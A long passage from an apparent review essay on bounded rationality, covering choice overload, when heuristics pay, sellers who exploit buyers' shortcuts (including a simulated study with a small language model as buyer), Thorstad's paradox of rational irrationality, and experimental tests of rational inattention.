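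Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found a significant overall effect of choice overload after accounting for four conditions: how hard the task is, how complex the options are, how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they mean to buy or just to look.

*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) offers an explanation for both results. Suppose satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak, then falls. If the peak is at 12 options, an experiment that compares 6 with 12 will find that more is better, and one that compares 12 with 30 will find the opposite. The peak may also differ between people, at 12 for a beginner and 40 for an expert. Zhang and Xu showed mathematically that the conflicting results are likely only if such a peak exists and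 varies between situations. If they are right, choice overload is real, but the number of options alone can't predict it.

Most of these experiments measured whether people chose anything or how satisfied they were, so they provide little evidence about whether people chose well. Someone choosing from 30 pencils could pick a better one than someone with fewer options, yet enjoy it less. The simulation is more informative about the quality of choices. In it, screening a list down to three options and then weighing those carefully took about a third fewer steps than weighing everything, and got 84% of the possible gain when the weights were similar.

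### Stakes and sample size

Shortcuts that only save effort should become less worthwhile as the stakes rise. With unequal weights, lexicographic choice gets 90% of the possible gain in 60 steps, and weighted adding gets all of it in 160. If a step takes two seconds and the agent's time is worth $30 an hour, the extra 100 steps cost $1.67. They are worth taking if a perfect choice is worth at least $16.70 more than a random one. The shortcut is therefore better for choosing a sandwich. For a health plan that could save $600, the agent should use weighted adding if it has time and can calculate accurately.

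People do seem to think harder when errors cost them money, as the bus experiments on anchoring found.

Shortcuts that improve accuracy are different, because higher stakes don't make a small sample larger. An agent with few examples and a lot at stake should look for more data or better prior knowledge. If it can't get either, it should keep the shortcut, because fitting a more flexible method to the same few examples could make its predictions worse.

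### When the environment changes

A rule can fail when conditions change, even if its user applies it as before. Suppose a doctor assumes that any patient with a fever has flu. Fever occurs in 80% of people with flu and 20% of her other patients. In winter, when 30% of her patients have flu, 63% of those with a fever have it. In summer, when 1% do, only 4% of those with a fever have it. The rule stops being useful in summer because flu is rare then, even though the fever rates in both groups are the same all year.

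The simulation shows a similar risk with shopping rules. Equal weighting scored 89 when the weights were similar and some options were plainly bad, but 27 when the weights were unequal and no options were plainly bad. A shopper who had used it successfully for years in the first kind of market would reasonably trust it in the second. Earlier examples fail in the same way. The stubborn reader of restaurant reviews, for instance, does better than an open-minded one only while restaurants rarely change.

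Sometimes people deliberately make a cue less reliable. Suppose a reader trusts claims she has heard many times, and 90 of the 100 claims she hears most often are true. A propaganda campaign then repeats 100 false claims until they are just as familiar. Now only 45% of the familiar claims are true. A deliberate change like this is worse than an ordinary one because, if she switches to trusting claims with an official-looking logo, the campaign can copy the logo.

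*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026) models readers as Bayesian reasoners who think only so far about a speaker's motives, remember only roughly how reliable a source is, and compare a claim with only a few others that come to mind. Vivid and repeated claims come to mind more easily, so these readers give them too much weight. In tests on two collections of fact-checked claims, partial awareness of speakers' motives seemed to be worse than none. Someone with a little training in spotting motives might therefore be easier to fool than someone with no training. But the readers were simulated, so this prediction would have to be tested on people.

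Time pressure may also make people easier to influence. People often avoid risk when outcomes are described as gains and seek it when the same outcomes are described as losses. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, this effect was larger under time pressure, and people also searched less of the information.

### Sellers who make prices complicated

An opponent who knows an agent's shortcut can design offers to exploit it. The woman with the 28 health plans checks that a plan costs under $40 a month, but not what it charges for each prescription. An insurer could cut a plan's monthly price from $45 to $39, so that it passes her check, and charge $10 more for each prescription. If she fills 12 prescriptions a year, the insurer loses $72 on the monthly price but collects $120 more on prescriptions, for a net gain of $48.

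Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, studied how such incentives might work when the buyer is an AI program. Two simulated sellers offer subscriptions, and the price of each depends on several terms:

total price = setup fee + months × (base charge + markup + charge for extra usage − credit)

Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 units of money. It also chooses to describe the terms plainly, reorder the clauses, or quote annual and per-100-unit figures that the buyer has to convert. The description never changes the price. The buyer knows what each service is worth to it and can take either offer or neither.

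The buyer was Qwen3-8B, a small language model from 2025. Ning limited the reasoning it could write before answering to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one version and 1,024 in another. Two more versions kept the 256-token limit but added help. In the calculator version, the model turned each contract into a calculation, and ordinary software solved it and picked the better offer. In the disclosure version, the model received the correct total prices but made the choice itself. Each version made 7,776 decisions, covering all 81 combinations of the sellers' choices in 48 scenarios, with the offers in both orders.

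Ning then calculated the pairs of strategies at which neither seller could profit by changing only its own. Where several pairs met this condition, Ning used the one worst for the buyer. The buyer's gain is the value of what it bought minus the price. The last two columns also allow for small costs of computing and of writing complicated descriptions.

| Buyer | Best choice made | Gain, all offers equally common | Gain after sellers respond | Sellers' profit after they respond |
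|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 33% | −2.4 | −31.0 | 89.8 |
| 1,024 tokens | 58% | 15.3 | −1.1 | 53.3 |
| 256 tokens and calculator | 84% | 31.9 | 32.9 | 49.4 |
| 256 tokens and correct totals | 69% | 26.9 | 53.1 | 34.9 |

With 256 tokens and no help, the buyer did about as well as picking at random from three choices. It would have done better by refusing every offer unread, which always earns zero. Once the sellers responded, the buyer with 1,024 tokens would also have done better by refusing every offer. Ignoring all the information was better than processing it badly in a market where sellers could profit from the buyer's mistakes.

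The calculator buyer made the most accurate choices, but the buyer given correct totals gained more after the sellers responded. The sellers settled on a markup of 4 against the calculator and none against correct totals. Complicated wording also earned sellers more against the calculator. When its rival charged a markup of 4 and reordered its clauses, a seller with the same markup earned 17.7 by describing its terms plainly and 28.2 by reordering its clauses too.

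The calculator's weakness was that the model sometimes set up the wrong sum for a contract. In one scenario the true prices were 166.8 and 288, but the model left out some charges and got 129 and 162. The software compared these figures correctly, but chose the service that gave the buyer a gain of 60 instead of the one that would have given 121.2.

It is less certain that giving the buyer correct totals works better than giving it a calculator. When Ning worked out the sellers' strategies from 32 scenarios and tested them on the other 16, the buyer with correct totals led the buyer with a calculator by 25.5 (95% interval 10.7 to 42.1). But when Ning resampled the scenarios and recalculated the strategies each time, the lead ranged from −13.3 to 33.8. The sellers were also simulated, with only three possible markups, and could not learn or change their products. Models stronger than Qwen3-8B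 should make fewer mistakes for sellers to exploit.

Ning also proved that a buyer who always calculated prices exactly would give sellers no reason to complicate their descriptions, if complicating them costs anything. A cruder rule, such as refusing any offer that takes more than a minute to understand, could have a similar effect. The buyer would miss some good deals, but sellers would lose sales by being obscure. The rule would work only if enough buyers followed it and sellers knew they did.

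### Knowing which shortcut to use

If the best shortcut depends on the situation, the agent has to recognise the situation. Payne and colleagues concluded that no shortcut does well everywhere, so people need a repertoire. But their results suggest that using only one can score just modestly worse. They tested four cases, with similar or unequal weights and with or without plainly bad options. With no time limit, lexicographic choice averaged 79 across the four cases, while picking the best shortcut for each case would have averaged about 85. With a limit of 50 steps, elimination by aspects averaged 56, compared with 62 for perfect selection. An agent that spent many steps working out which case it was in could lose more than it gained.

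But the simulation specified for every rule which attribute mattered most, and real agents have to find that out. They also face far more than four kinds of situation. Suppose an agent can remember five rules and has 30 candidates. There are 142,506 sets of five, and it can't just take the five that work best individually, because they may all work in the same situations and leave it without a good rule for the rest.

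The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have proved that fitting a set of heuristics to an environment is intractable in general, even if the set only has to meet a minimal standard. The problem remained intractable under several plausible extra assumptions they tried. Finding the right heuristics may therefore be as infeasible as the calculations that classical rationality requires. This is a problem for defenders of heuristics, who often object to classical rationality because nobody could carry out those calculations.

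Evolution and learning can also try only a limited number of combinations, so the usual reply doesn't refute the theorem. That reply is that nobody has to do those calculations because evolution and experience supply the rules, as experience did for the clerk who learned when to skim a file.

However, the theorem concerns the worst case. It implies that no feasible process can guarantee a good set of heuristics for every possible environment, but it leaves open how well evolution or learning does in the environments that exist. Trial and error could work well if similar situations call for similar rules. Still, a common heuristic's survival doesn't prove that it suits its environment, so researchers have to check each case. They found a good fit among the Duke students, who changed how they searched when the probabilities changed.

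Learning is least reliable when the environment changes quickly or somebody is working against the learner. For example, a seller who tests a new price every day can learn about a buyer much faster than someone who buys insurance once a year can learn about the seller.

### The conditions compared

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | Favours comparing all options on a few attributes over weighing a few options fully | Strong in simulations, moderate for people |
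| Facts easy to find or to take in at a glance | Decides which shortcut is fastest | Strong: two experiments with large, opposite effects |
| Many options | Favours screening out most of them first; sometimes lowers satisfaction or the chance of choosing anything | Strong that careful weighing takes longer; average effect on satisfaction and choice is close to zero |
| Many attributes per option | Makes a large set of options more of a burden | Suggestive: a few small experiments |
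| Unequal attributes | Favours lexicographic choice; similar attributes favour equal weighting | Strong: mathematics, simulations and the way students searched |
| Small sample | Favours simple rules over flexible methods that lack a good prior | Strong: many real data sets |
| High stakes | Favours more thought, if the agent has the time, data and precision to benefit | Clear in theory, moderate for people |
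| Changing environment | Turns a well-fitted shortcut into a bad one until the agent notices | Strong in simulations, little direct evidence from people |
| Deliberately misleading cues | Makes popular cues unreliable | Clear in theory, weak for people |
| Opponent who knows the shortcut | Lets the opponent profit from predictable errors; can favour refusing offers outright | Suggestive: simulated sellers and one small AI model |

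## If a shortcut pays, is the agent still irrational?

Even a shortcut that suits its situation will sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose a doctor is alone in an emergency department for five hours with 60 chest-pain patients waiting, about six of whom are having heart attacks. A full assessment never misses a heart attack but takes half an hour, so she could assess only ten people and would catch one of the six on average. Instead, she spends five minutes on each patient, checking whether the heart tracing is abnormal, whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw, and whether the patient is over 60. She admits anyone who meets any of these criteria and sends the rest home. This way she sees all 60 people and catches 90% of the heart attacks.

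One man of 45 answers no to all three of her questions. Only about 1.5% of patients who do so are having heart attacks. But he then mentions that two of his brothers had heart attacks in their forties. If such a history is 30 times as common among patients who are having heart attacks as among the others, his risk is 31% by Bayes' rule. None of her questions is about brothers, so she diagnoses indigestion and sends him home, although he is having a heart attack.

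This is more than bad luck, because she had evidence of the heart attack and didn't use it. She would have had none if the man had no family history. But she couldn't have stopped to think about every such remark. If half of the 40 or so patients with three noes mentioned something that might matter, and she spent 15 minutes on each, she would need about another five hours.

### Four claims that can't all be true

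1. The doctor is rational to use the three-question rule.
2. She applies it correctly, and so she sends the man home.
3. Sending him home is irrational, because on her evidence admitting him has a higher expected utility.
4. An act is rational if it results from the correct use of a rational method.

The first, second and fourth claims imply that sending him home is rational, which contradicts the third. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls this the problem of rational irrationality. His own example is a traveller who sensibly books the first hotel that costs under $150, has three stars, serves breakfast and is within five miles of a conference. She misses an excellent $100 room six miles away and gets a barely adequate one for nearly $150.

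The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that when deliberation is not worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Most philosophers would rather give up one of the four claims. A strict defender of the classical norms could reject the first and insist that the doctor weigh everything, but the doctor would then miss most of the heart attacks in the waiting room.

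The doctor's rule may be optimal once we count the time and effort of thinking, but that doesn't settle whether she was right to send this man home. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that the procedures of limited agents are fully optimal when we count these, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Using the rule saves the doctor time, but once she has heard about the brothers, admitting the man takes no longer than discharging him.

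### Lowering the standard

One answer is that a rational act only has to be good enough, not the best. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a view of this kind in 1984. It suits small decisions well. A shopper shouldn't have to study a shelf of vinegars for half an hour to be rational, and the traveller's choice of an adequate hotel room would count as rational too.

But the view also permits people to turn down free improvements. Slote imagined a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price although she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Unlike Simon's house seller, who might never get a better offer, she has no reason to settle. As Thorstad points out, she could at least give the extra money to charity.

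Lowering the standard doesn't help defend the doctor's decision as rational. Sending home a man with a 31% chance of a heart attack isn't good enough on any sensible threshold. If we lowered the threshold until it was, a doctor with one patient and plenty of time could do the same and count as rational.

### Judging the act by how the agent chose it

A more popular answer keeps the fourth claim and rejects the third. In 1976 Simon wrote that "Behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On this view, the doctor was rational to send the man home because she was rational to use the rule. This fits the idea that she doesn't deserve punishment.

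Thorstad objects that Simon's view hides mistakes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the pair would cost $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. People answer such questions more slowly and less confidently than questions with no tempting wrong answer, so they seem to notice the risk of error. But nobody can check every quick answer, and any sensible policy for when to check will miss some errors. If people's policy is rational, then on Simon's view the answer of 10 cents is rational too.

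Someone who agrees with Simon could reply that we should judge the answer only by the reasoning that directly produced it. On this view, treating "$1 more than the ball" as if it meant "$1" is a bad way to solve the problem, whatever policy allowed it. But this reply separates the quality of the reasoning from the quality of the policy, which is most of what Thorstad wants.

The doctor's case raises a similar difficulty. Her rule sends home both the man with the brothers and the man with no family history, so the two decisions are equally rational by Simon's standard. A colleague who knew what she had heard would call back only the first man. The colleague has had time to think, so this doesn't prove that the doctor decided irrationally. But the evidence she already had favoured admitting the first man and discharging the second, and Simon's standard doesn't account for that difference.

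### Judging the act and the method separately

Thorstad rejects the fourth claim. An act is rational if no other available act has a higher expected utility. A method of deciding is rational if no other available method has a higher expected utility, after counting the time and effort each takes. So the doctor was rational to use the rule but irrational to send the man home. Thorstad adds that we should usually focus at least as much on the method as on the act.

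This can matter in practice. Thorstad describes a mother who is so busy finding money for food, school and electricity that she gives little thought to a loan. She can't repay it, and her family loses its home. Some people think society doesn't owe housing to those who became homeless through their own irrational choices. On that view, what she is owed may depend on whether we judge her decision about the loan, which was irrational, or how she divided her attention, which was rational. In the same way, a hospital could compensate the patient for a wrong decision without disciplining the doctor.

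Thorstad also argues that the loan must have been irrational because the mother's family can blame her for it. This is less convincing, because the family could be angry about the loan and still agree that she had no better way to decide.

The main drawback of separating the two judgments is that the doctor can satisfy both only by luck, because she can't work out which patients are exceptions without spending the time the rule is meant to save. Thorstad accepts this in the Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)*, a summary of his later book, where he says people could have avoided many irrational attitudes only by thinking irrationally. So the doctor couldn't have reliably followed the advice "she should have admitted him" that night, but it is useful afterwards as a reason to call the man back and perhaps to add a fourth question to the rule.

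### Deciding how to decide

We can also ask whether the doctor was rational in how she chose her rule. Thorstad describes someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, she can choose a method for choosing amounts, and before that a method for choosing methods. In practice, people escape this regress by learning from experience which methods work. It is still a philosophical problem, because if a choice is rational only when the agent rationally chose how to make it, nobody can make one rational choice without first making infinitely many others.

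In 1991 Barton Lipman proposed combining all the levels. He proved that the series of problems eventually converges on a single problem, which contains every act and every method of deciding at every level. A rational agent should take the best option in it. But convergence typically takes uncountably many steps, so it is hard to believe that a doctor with five minutes faces this problem. Philippe Mongin studied how rational methods relate to rational acts in such models, and found that a solution exists only if the agent's method gives the same result whatever the state of the world, which for a doctor would mean sending every patient home or none.

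Jon Elster suggested in 1983 that the agent should stop deliberating at some level and settle for something good enough. Thorstad agrees that she should stop, but replies that Elster hasn't explained why stopping is rational. To settle for something good enough, she needs a threshold and an order in which to look at the options, and she could deliberate about those too.

Thorstad avoids the regress by treating each level as a separate problem with its own best option, so a rational choice at one level doesn't require a rational choice at the next. At a high level, the best option is usually to do nothing, because thinking about how to think about how to think takes more effort than it could be worth. The doctor is rational to use her rule if it is the best method available to her, even if she has never compared it with others.

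This seems right, but it may count too many agents as rational. A doctor who picked the same rule because of her horoscope shouldn't qualify. Thorstad's later theory excludes her by requiring that an agent respond to the reasons it has. Responding to a reason can't always mean deliberating about it, or the regress would start again. A feeling of doubt that makes the doctor pause could count as a response.

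### Thorstad's wider theory and its critics

Thorstad (2024), in *Inquiry Under Bounds*, develops these ideas into a theory of how limited agents should investigate questions. It has three parts:

- A method is right if it is the best one available, judged by the good it promotes. Good outcomes include knowledge as well as welfare. The same test applies to acts and other things under an agent's control.
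- An agent is rational to use the method if it is right and the agent uses it in response to its reasons.
- Those reasons depend on the agent's total evidence, so a doctor isn't irrational for missing something that she had no sign of.

Thorstad wants the theory to explain why some shortcuts are worse than others. In the Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, he says he might defend someone who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine, but not someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. Both assumptions are shortcuts based on what usually happens, but the second mistake does much more harm.

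Z Quanbeck, one of three philosophers who respond to Thorstad's book in the discussion following Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, raises the most serious objection for anyone who wants to defend shortcuts. Thorstad wants to show that many apparent biases come from rational thinking, but he counts thinking as rational only if it is the best available. Evidence that anchoring gives fairly accurate answers for little effort doesn't show that it was the best use of someone's time, or that the question was worth asking. By this standard, a person who reads celebrity gossip could be irrational however cleverly she reads it. Quanbeck suggests recognising several kinds of rationality, so that someone could be rational in pursuing the truth even if she should have been doing something else.

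Thorstad replies that separate kinds of rationality could be even more demanding. A separate rationality of learning might require everyone to live like the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth. Thorstad also suggests that rationality could come in degrees. This makes the theory less harsh, but accepting it means conceding much of Quanbeck's point. The doctor's rule is far better than full assessments, but a rule with a fourth question might be better still. If all we know is that her rule did well, we can call it fairly rational at most.

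Alexandra Peláez argues that inquiry also has standards of its own. Someone who sets out to choose a cereal and starts comparing scissors has gone wrong, and not just because she is wasting time. Someone else may carefully investigate a conspiracy theory that isn't worth investigating. Thorstad answers that an inquiry can be good of its kind without being a rational thing to do. Similarly, the doctor could ask her three questions well or badly, whether or not she should be using them.

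Jeremy Shipley accepts most of the theory but asks how much evidence is enough to justify a belief. Only evidence can count in favour of the belief that the man has indigestion, but the amount she needs might depend on what happens if she is wrong. Thorstad says his theory is compatible with this. If Shipley is right, her diagnosis is even harder to defend.

### What ideal norms are for

Jennifer Rose Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) defends the study of norms that nobody can meet, even if limited agents are often rational to use shortcuts. What someone ought to do is the best thing possible given the facts we choose to hold fixed. Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00. But given that it is 5:40 and the library is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and the second makes sense only because the first does. Similarly, a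 thinker ought to use all her evidence, but given that she has forgotten some of it, she ought to use what she remembers.

This gives another way out of the puzzle about the doctor. She ought to have admitted the man, and given that she had five minutes for each patient, she ought to have used the rule. These judgments are compatible because they hold different facts fixed. We also need the ideal norm to call the rule a shortcut, since without it we couldn't say that she had left out something relevant.

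The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about arithmetic. The axioms that define the natural numbers settle which sums are correct, even though teachers don't use them to teach addition and children don't think in terms of them. A good way of teaching addition still has to lead to correct sums.

Carr goes further and argues that only ideal norms are free of convention. Someone might leap straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The theorem does follow from the axioms, but most people would call the inference a lucky guess. Carr explains this by saying that people need to share a short list of accepted inferences so that they can trust what others tell them, and that several lists would have worked equally well. So the best way for a limited thinker to reason need not be the one that most resembles the ideal.

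In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes denies that ordinary standards are just conventions. In his theory, people should believe something only if they can reliably get it right. A perfect mind should believe a very hard theorem because it can prove it, but someone who would only be guessing should suspend judgment. If the evidence makes rain exactly 67.745% likely, the perfect mind should believe that figure, but an ordinary person can reasonably put the chance between 50% and 80%.

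Whether the doctor's diagnosis passes this test depends on how we describe her method. She is right 98.5% of the time when she rules out a heart attack after three noes, but 69% of the time when the patient also has a family history like this man's. Hughes thinks we can usually recognise a reliable method without a general principle for describing methods, but here we would need one.

*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues that we should check whether results about ideal thinkers hold in other settings before treating them as fundamental. Good's theorem, for example, can fail for an agent that misreads its evidence. Ideal norms can identify what the doctor's rule leaves out, but they can't establish that she should try to include it.

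### Which limits count as excuses?

If every weakness counts as a limit, almost any behaviour can look rational, including the neighbour's choice of a health plan by its logo. People usually excuse a thinker for having a small memory or working slowly, but not for bias, wishful thinking or overrating their own driving. Carr doubts that a principled line separates the two groups. Wishful thinking is about as common among humans as forgetting, and people can improve their memory with practice, just as they can reduce their biases.

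Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, proposes that a limit counts in judging an agent's rationality only if it belongs to the agent's cognitive architecture, the features of its mind that are stable over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity qualifies, but the current contents of memory don't, and neither does a poor strategy, because the same mind could have used a better one. So if the doctor reads a borderline tracing as normal because she wants to go home, that motive doesn't excuse her.

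Laziness needs a different treatment, because effort is a real burden. Suppose she uses the three questions on quiet nights, when she has only four patients. Full assessments would take her 100 minutes longer, and on average she would catch one more heart attack every 25 nights. That is about 42 hours of extra work for each heart attack, which would be worth doing even if she hated every minute. Her dislike of the work counts, but here it is outweighed, and she could still do the full assessments.

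Habits are harder to classify. Suppose the doctor learned her rule 20 years ago and has never checked for a better one. Thorstad says we should hold architecture fixed because nobody can change it at the moment of choice, but she can't change a 20-year habit at that moment either. What someone can do depends on what we hold fixed. Hughes borrows an example from David Lewis, who said he could speak Finnish in the sense that, unlike an ape, he had the right larynx and nervous system, but couldn't in the sense that he had never learned it. The doctor may be doing her best tonight with the rule she knows, and still have been irrational not to update it last year.

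Patients with somatoparaphrenia believe that one of their limbs belongs to somebody else, and they invent elaborate explanations when someone proves them wrong. Carr treats this as a standard case of irrationality, although the patients can't help it. Thorstad's test seems to excuse them if brain damage has changed their cognitive architecture. But Thorstad could say that the belief is irrational even if the patients are thinking as well as their brains allow.

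Under Thorstad's test, standards can also differ between people. A diagnostician who could weigh the man's family history in two seconds would be irrational to ignore it, even if the doctor in the example was not. To apply the test, we would have to know whether the doctor is slow because of a fixed feature of her mind or because she lacks practice, and she may not know that herself.

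## How can the claim be tested?

A man takes the first health plan on his list, although ten minutes of comparison would have saved him $200. Someone can defend his choice by saying that thinking costs him more than $1,200 an hour. If the comparison would have saved him $2,000, the defender can raise the figure to $12,000. Anyone who sets the cost of thinking, or the limits on memory, precision or time, after seeing the choice can defend any mistake this way.

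Several researchers raised this objection in commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths' article on resource rationality. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus wrote that in the limit "the claim is meaningless", since a brain's structure constrains whatever the brain does. They also listed errors that no sensible trade-off seems to explain, such as people driving drunk and parachutists forgetting to pull their ripcords. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that the theory allows a different limit for every kind of task, which invites "just-so" stories. They would allow only a limit on how much information a system can carry. Cvetomir Dimov added that limits are hard to measure because even simple behaviour depends on most of the mind at once.

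Lieder and Griffiths reply that their method already requires limits to be "empirically grounded or empirically tested". That is the right standard, but it protects a theory only when researchers meet it. They also say that the assumption that people use their limited resources well is only a tool for finding out how the mind works, and that the method's successes can't prove it true. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't provide a test of the claim that irrational-seeming behaviour helps. To explain why people forget passport numbers, they suggest that memory may suit the environments in which people evolved. A defender could also use that explanation after the fact, unless someone first says what those environments were like.

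Some errors are hard to explain by any cognitive limit. Eric Mandelbaum and his co-authors describe a 1975 study in which Christians read a fake news report that newly found letters disproved the divinity of Jesus. Those who believed the report ended up with stronger faith. Limited attention or memory could explain why people change their minds too little, but it less easily explains why they move in the wrong direction. Lieder and Griffiths reply that rational models of such reversals exist. But Mandelbaum and his co-authors had already set aside one of the models Lieder and Griffiths cite, because it assumes that people distrust the source, and these readers did not.

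### Seven steps

Researchers can give the claim a real chance of failing if they fix the costs and limits before they see the results, and then do the following:

1. Name the norm that the behaviour breaks, and measure by how much.
2. Measure the limit in a separate task, so that the behaviour is not the only evidence for its own excuse.
3. Work out the best policy for an agent with that limit.
4. Name a rival explanation, such as carelessness, and find a case where it predicts something different.
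5. Vary the load, and say beforehand which way the behaviour should move.
6. Get some agents to follow the norm, and compare what each group earns after the cost of effort.
7. Predict new choices without adjusting the model.

Many studies stop after finding that the best policy under some limit resembles what people do. That shows only that the behaviour could be sensible. The bus experiments on anchoring went further by charging people for time and checking whether they adjusted less. But nobody in those experiments had to keep adjusting all the way, so we don't know how much that would have cost them.

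Naming the norm matters because almost everyone breaks some norm, and the same person can look rational under one and irrational under another. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget between three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three events, and people knew the exact probability of only one event. The paper scores each person by how much of the budget their inconsistent choices wasted. Only 20 people were perfectly consistent with having any stable preferences, and none were perfectly consistent with expected utility theory. If we allow waste of up to 10%, 29% of people pass the test for expected utility, while 68% pass a weaker test that rules out plainly worse choices but allows people to dislike unknown odds.

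### Testing attention without knowing its cost

The man who skipped the comparison might spend an hour that same evening searching to save $30 on shoes. That would undermine the defence of his choice, because an hour of his time can't be worth both more than $1,200 and less than $30. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) turned this kind of reasoning into a general test. Researchers can check both of its conditions without knowing what attention costs.

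The first condition is that the agent makes the best use of what it has learned. Suppose a clerk checks 100 insurance claims, half of them fraudulent. She approves 45 of the genuine claims and 30 of the fraudulent ones, and rejects the rest. She earns $1 for each right answer, loses $2 for approving a fraudulent claim, and gets nothing for rejecting a genuine one. Her 75 approvals earn $45 and lose $60, a net loss of $15. If she had rejected those 75 claims instead, she would have earned $30. The effort of examining the claims can't justify the approvals, because she had already made that effort and could have rejected the claims without any more.

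In general, let P_i(a, ω) be the probability that the true state is ω and the agent takes action a in problem i, and let u_i(a, ω) be the payoff. For every action a that the agent takes and every alternative b:

Σ_ω P_i(a, ω) u_i(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω P_i(a, ω) u_i(b, ω)

The second condition is that the agent can't gain by moving its attention from one problem to another. Suppose the clerk now earns $1 for a right answer on a small claim and $10 on a large one, and nothing for a wrong answer. She is right about 80% of the small claims and 60% of the large ones, so from one claim of each kind she earns $0.80 + $6.00 = $6.80 on average. If the two kinds of claim are equally hard to check, she could swap the amounts of attention she gives them and earn $0.60 + $8.00 = $8.60 for the same total attention. The effort of paying attention therefore can't justify the $1.80 she loses by not swapping.

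To write this generally, let G_i(P_j) be the most the agent could earn in problem i with what it learned in problem j:

G_i(P_j) = Σ_a max_b Σ_ω P_j(a, ω) u_i(b, ω)

Then for any cycle of problems 1 to J:

G_1(P_1) + G_2(P_2) + … + G_J(P_J) ≥ G_1(P_2) + G_2(P_3) + … + G_J(P_1)

Choices are optimal for some cost of attention if and only if they meet both conditions. The exponential rule from the theory of rational inattention meets both, but so do many other rules.

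The test is easy to pass, though. A clerk who tossed a coin for every claim would be right half the time whatever the prize, so swapping her attention between claims would make no difference and she would pass. Her results would be consistent with finding it very hard to pay attention. The test can therefore identify people who direct their attention to the wrong places, but not whether they use the right amount of it.

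### What happens when the prize changes

Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh showed 52 people screens of 100 balls and asked whether 49 or 51 of them were red. Each person made 50 choices at each of four prize levels. In the choice that counted for payment, a right answer gave a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results, and its figures imply that people were right 67%, 71%, 72% and 75% of the time, respectively.

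These choices meet both conditions. At every prize level, people who answered "49" were right more often than wrong, and so were people who answered "51". They earned on average 3.3 + 28.5 = 31.8 percentage points of winning chance across the two lowest prizes. If they had given each of these prizes the attention they gave the other, they would have earned 3.6 + 26.7 = 30.3. In the working-paper version of their article, Caplin and Dean (2014) also found that people adjust their attention to incentives as the theory predicts in simple cases.

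Caplin, Martin and colleagues used the data to answer a further question. Some theories give people a fixed amount of attention, while others let them use more at a price. In their commentary on resource rationality, Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford noted that the two kinds of limit predict different responses when circumstances change. If attention is fixed and costs nothing to use, people should do their best even for a small prize, so for any two problems:

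G_i(P_i) ≥ G_i(P_j)

If attention is fixed, people should be equally accurate at every prize in tasks like these. Caplin and colleagues checked this in five tasks from earlier experiments. The table gives accuracy at the lowest and highest prizes (for dots and angles, the lowest and highest quarter of prizes) and the p-value for the hypothesis that attention is fixed.

| Task | Lowest prizes | Highest prizes | p-value |
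|---|---|---|---|
| Are 49 or 51 balls red? | 67% | 75% | < 0.01 |
| Are there more 7-sided or 9-sided shapes? | 63% | 68% | < 0.01 |
| How many dots, from 38 to 42? | 48% | 71% | < 0.01 |
| Are three or four of seven equations correct? | 83% | 84% | 0.38 |
| How wide is this angle, from 35° to 55°? | 45% | 44% | 0.54 |

Fixed attention is clearly wrong for the first three tasks. It fits well for angles, probably because looking harder at an angle doesn't help much, whereas people can count dots more carefully. The equations are less informative, because people were already right more than 80% of the time for the smallest prize. Because the tasks differ, researchers can't measure a limit in one and assume it works the same way in another. An algorithm that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays also broke the fixed-attention condition but met the other two.

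These results are good evidence that people trade effort for money, but weaker evidence that they make the trade well. In the ball task, accuracy rose by about eight points when the expected prize for a right answer rose from $2 to $38. Whether that was the right response depends on how unpleasant it is to study 100 balls, which nobody measured. The main analysis also pooled everyone's choices, so some individuals could have violated the conditions without affecting the overall result.

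### Changing the limit itself

Changing how much attention people have is a more direct test than offering a larger prize, which gives them a reason to use more of it. Chung, Doren and colleagues tried this with drugs in *Improving Rationality by Increasing Attention*. They randomly assigned 160 healthy volunteers in Zurich to four groups of 40, which took reboxetine (a drug that raises levels of the brain chemical noradrenaline), methylphenidate (Ritalin), nicotine or a placebo. Everyone swallowed a pill and chewed gum with a drop of hot sauce to hide the taste, so neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

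The volunteers then made 20 choices, each from 11 lotteries and within 15 seconds. Every lottery had two equally likely payments. Some lotteries were worse than others on offer. For example, a lottery that pays 49 or 22 is worse than one that pays 108 or 27, however cautious the person is.

| Group | Plainly worse choices | People who made none (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 3.4% | 25 |
| Nicotine | 2.8% | 29 |
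| Methylphenidate | 2.1% | 30 |
| Reboxetine | 1.9% | 34 |

People on reboxetine also made fewer choices that formed preference cycles, and they wasted less money through inconsistent choices. Their attitudes to risk did not change noticeably, so the drug didn't just make them prefer lotteries that are easy to compare. The effects of the other two drugs were smaller and mostly not significant.

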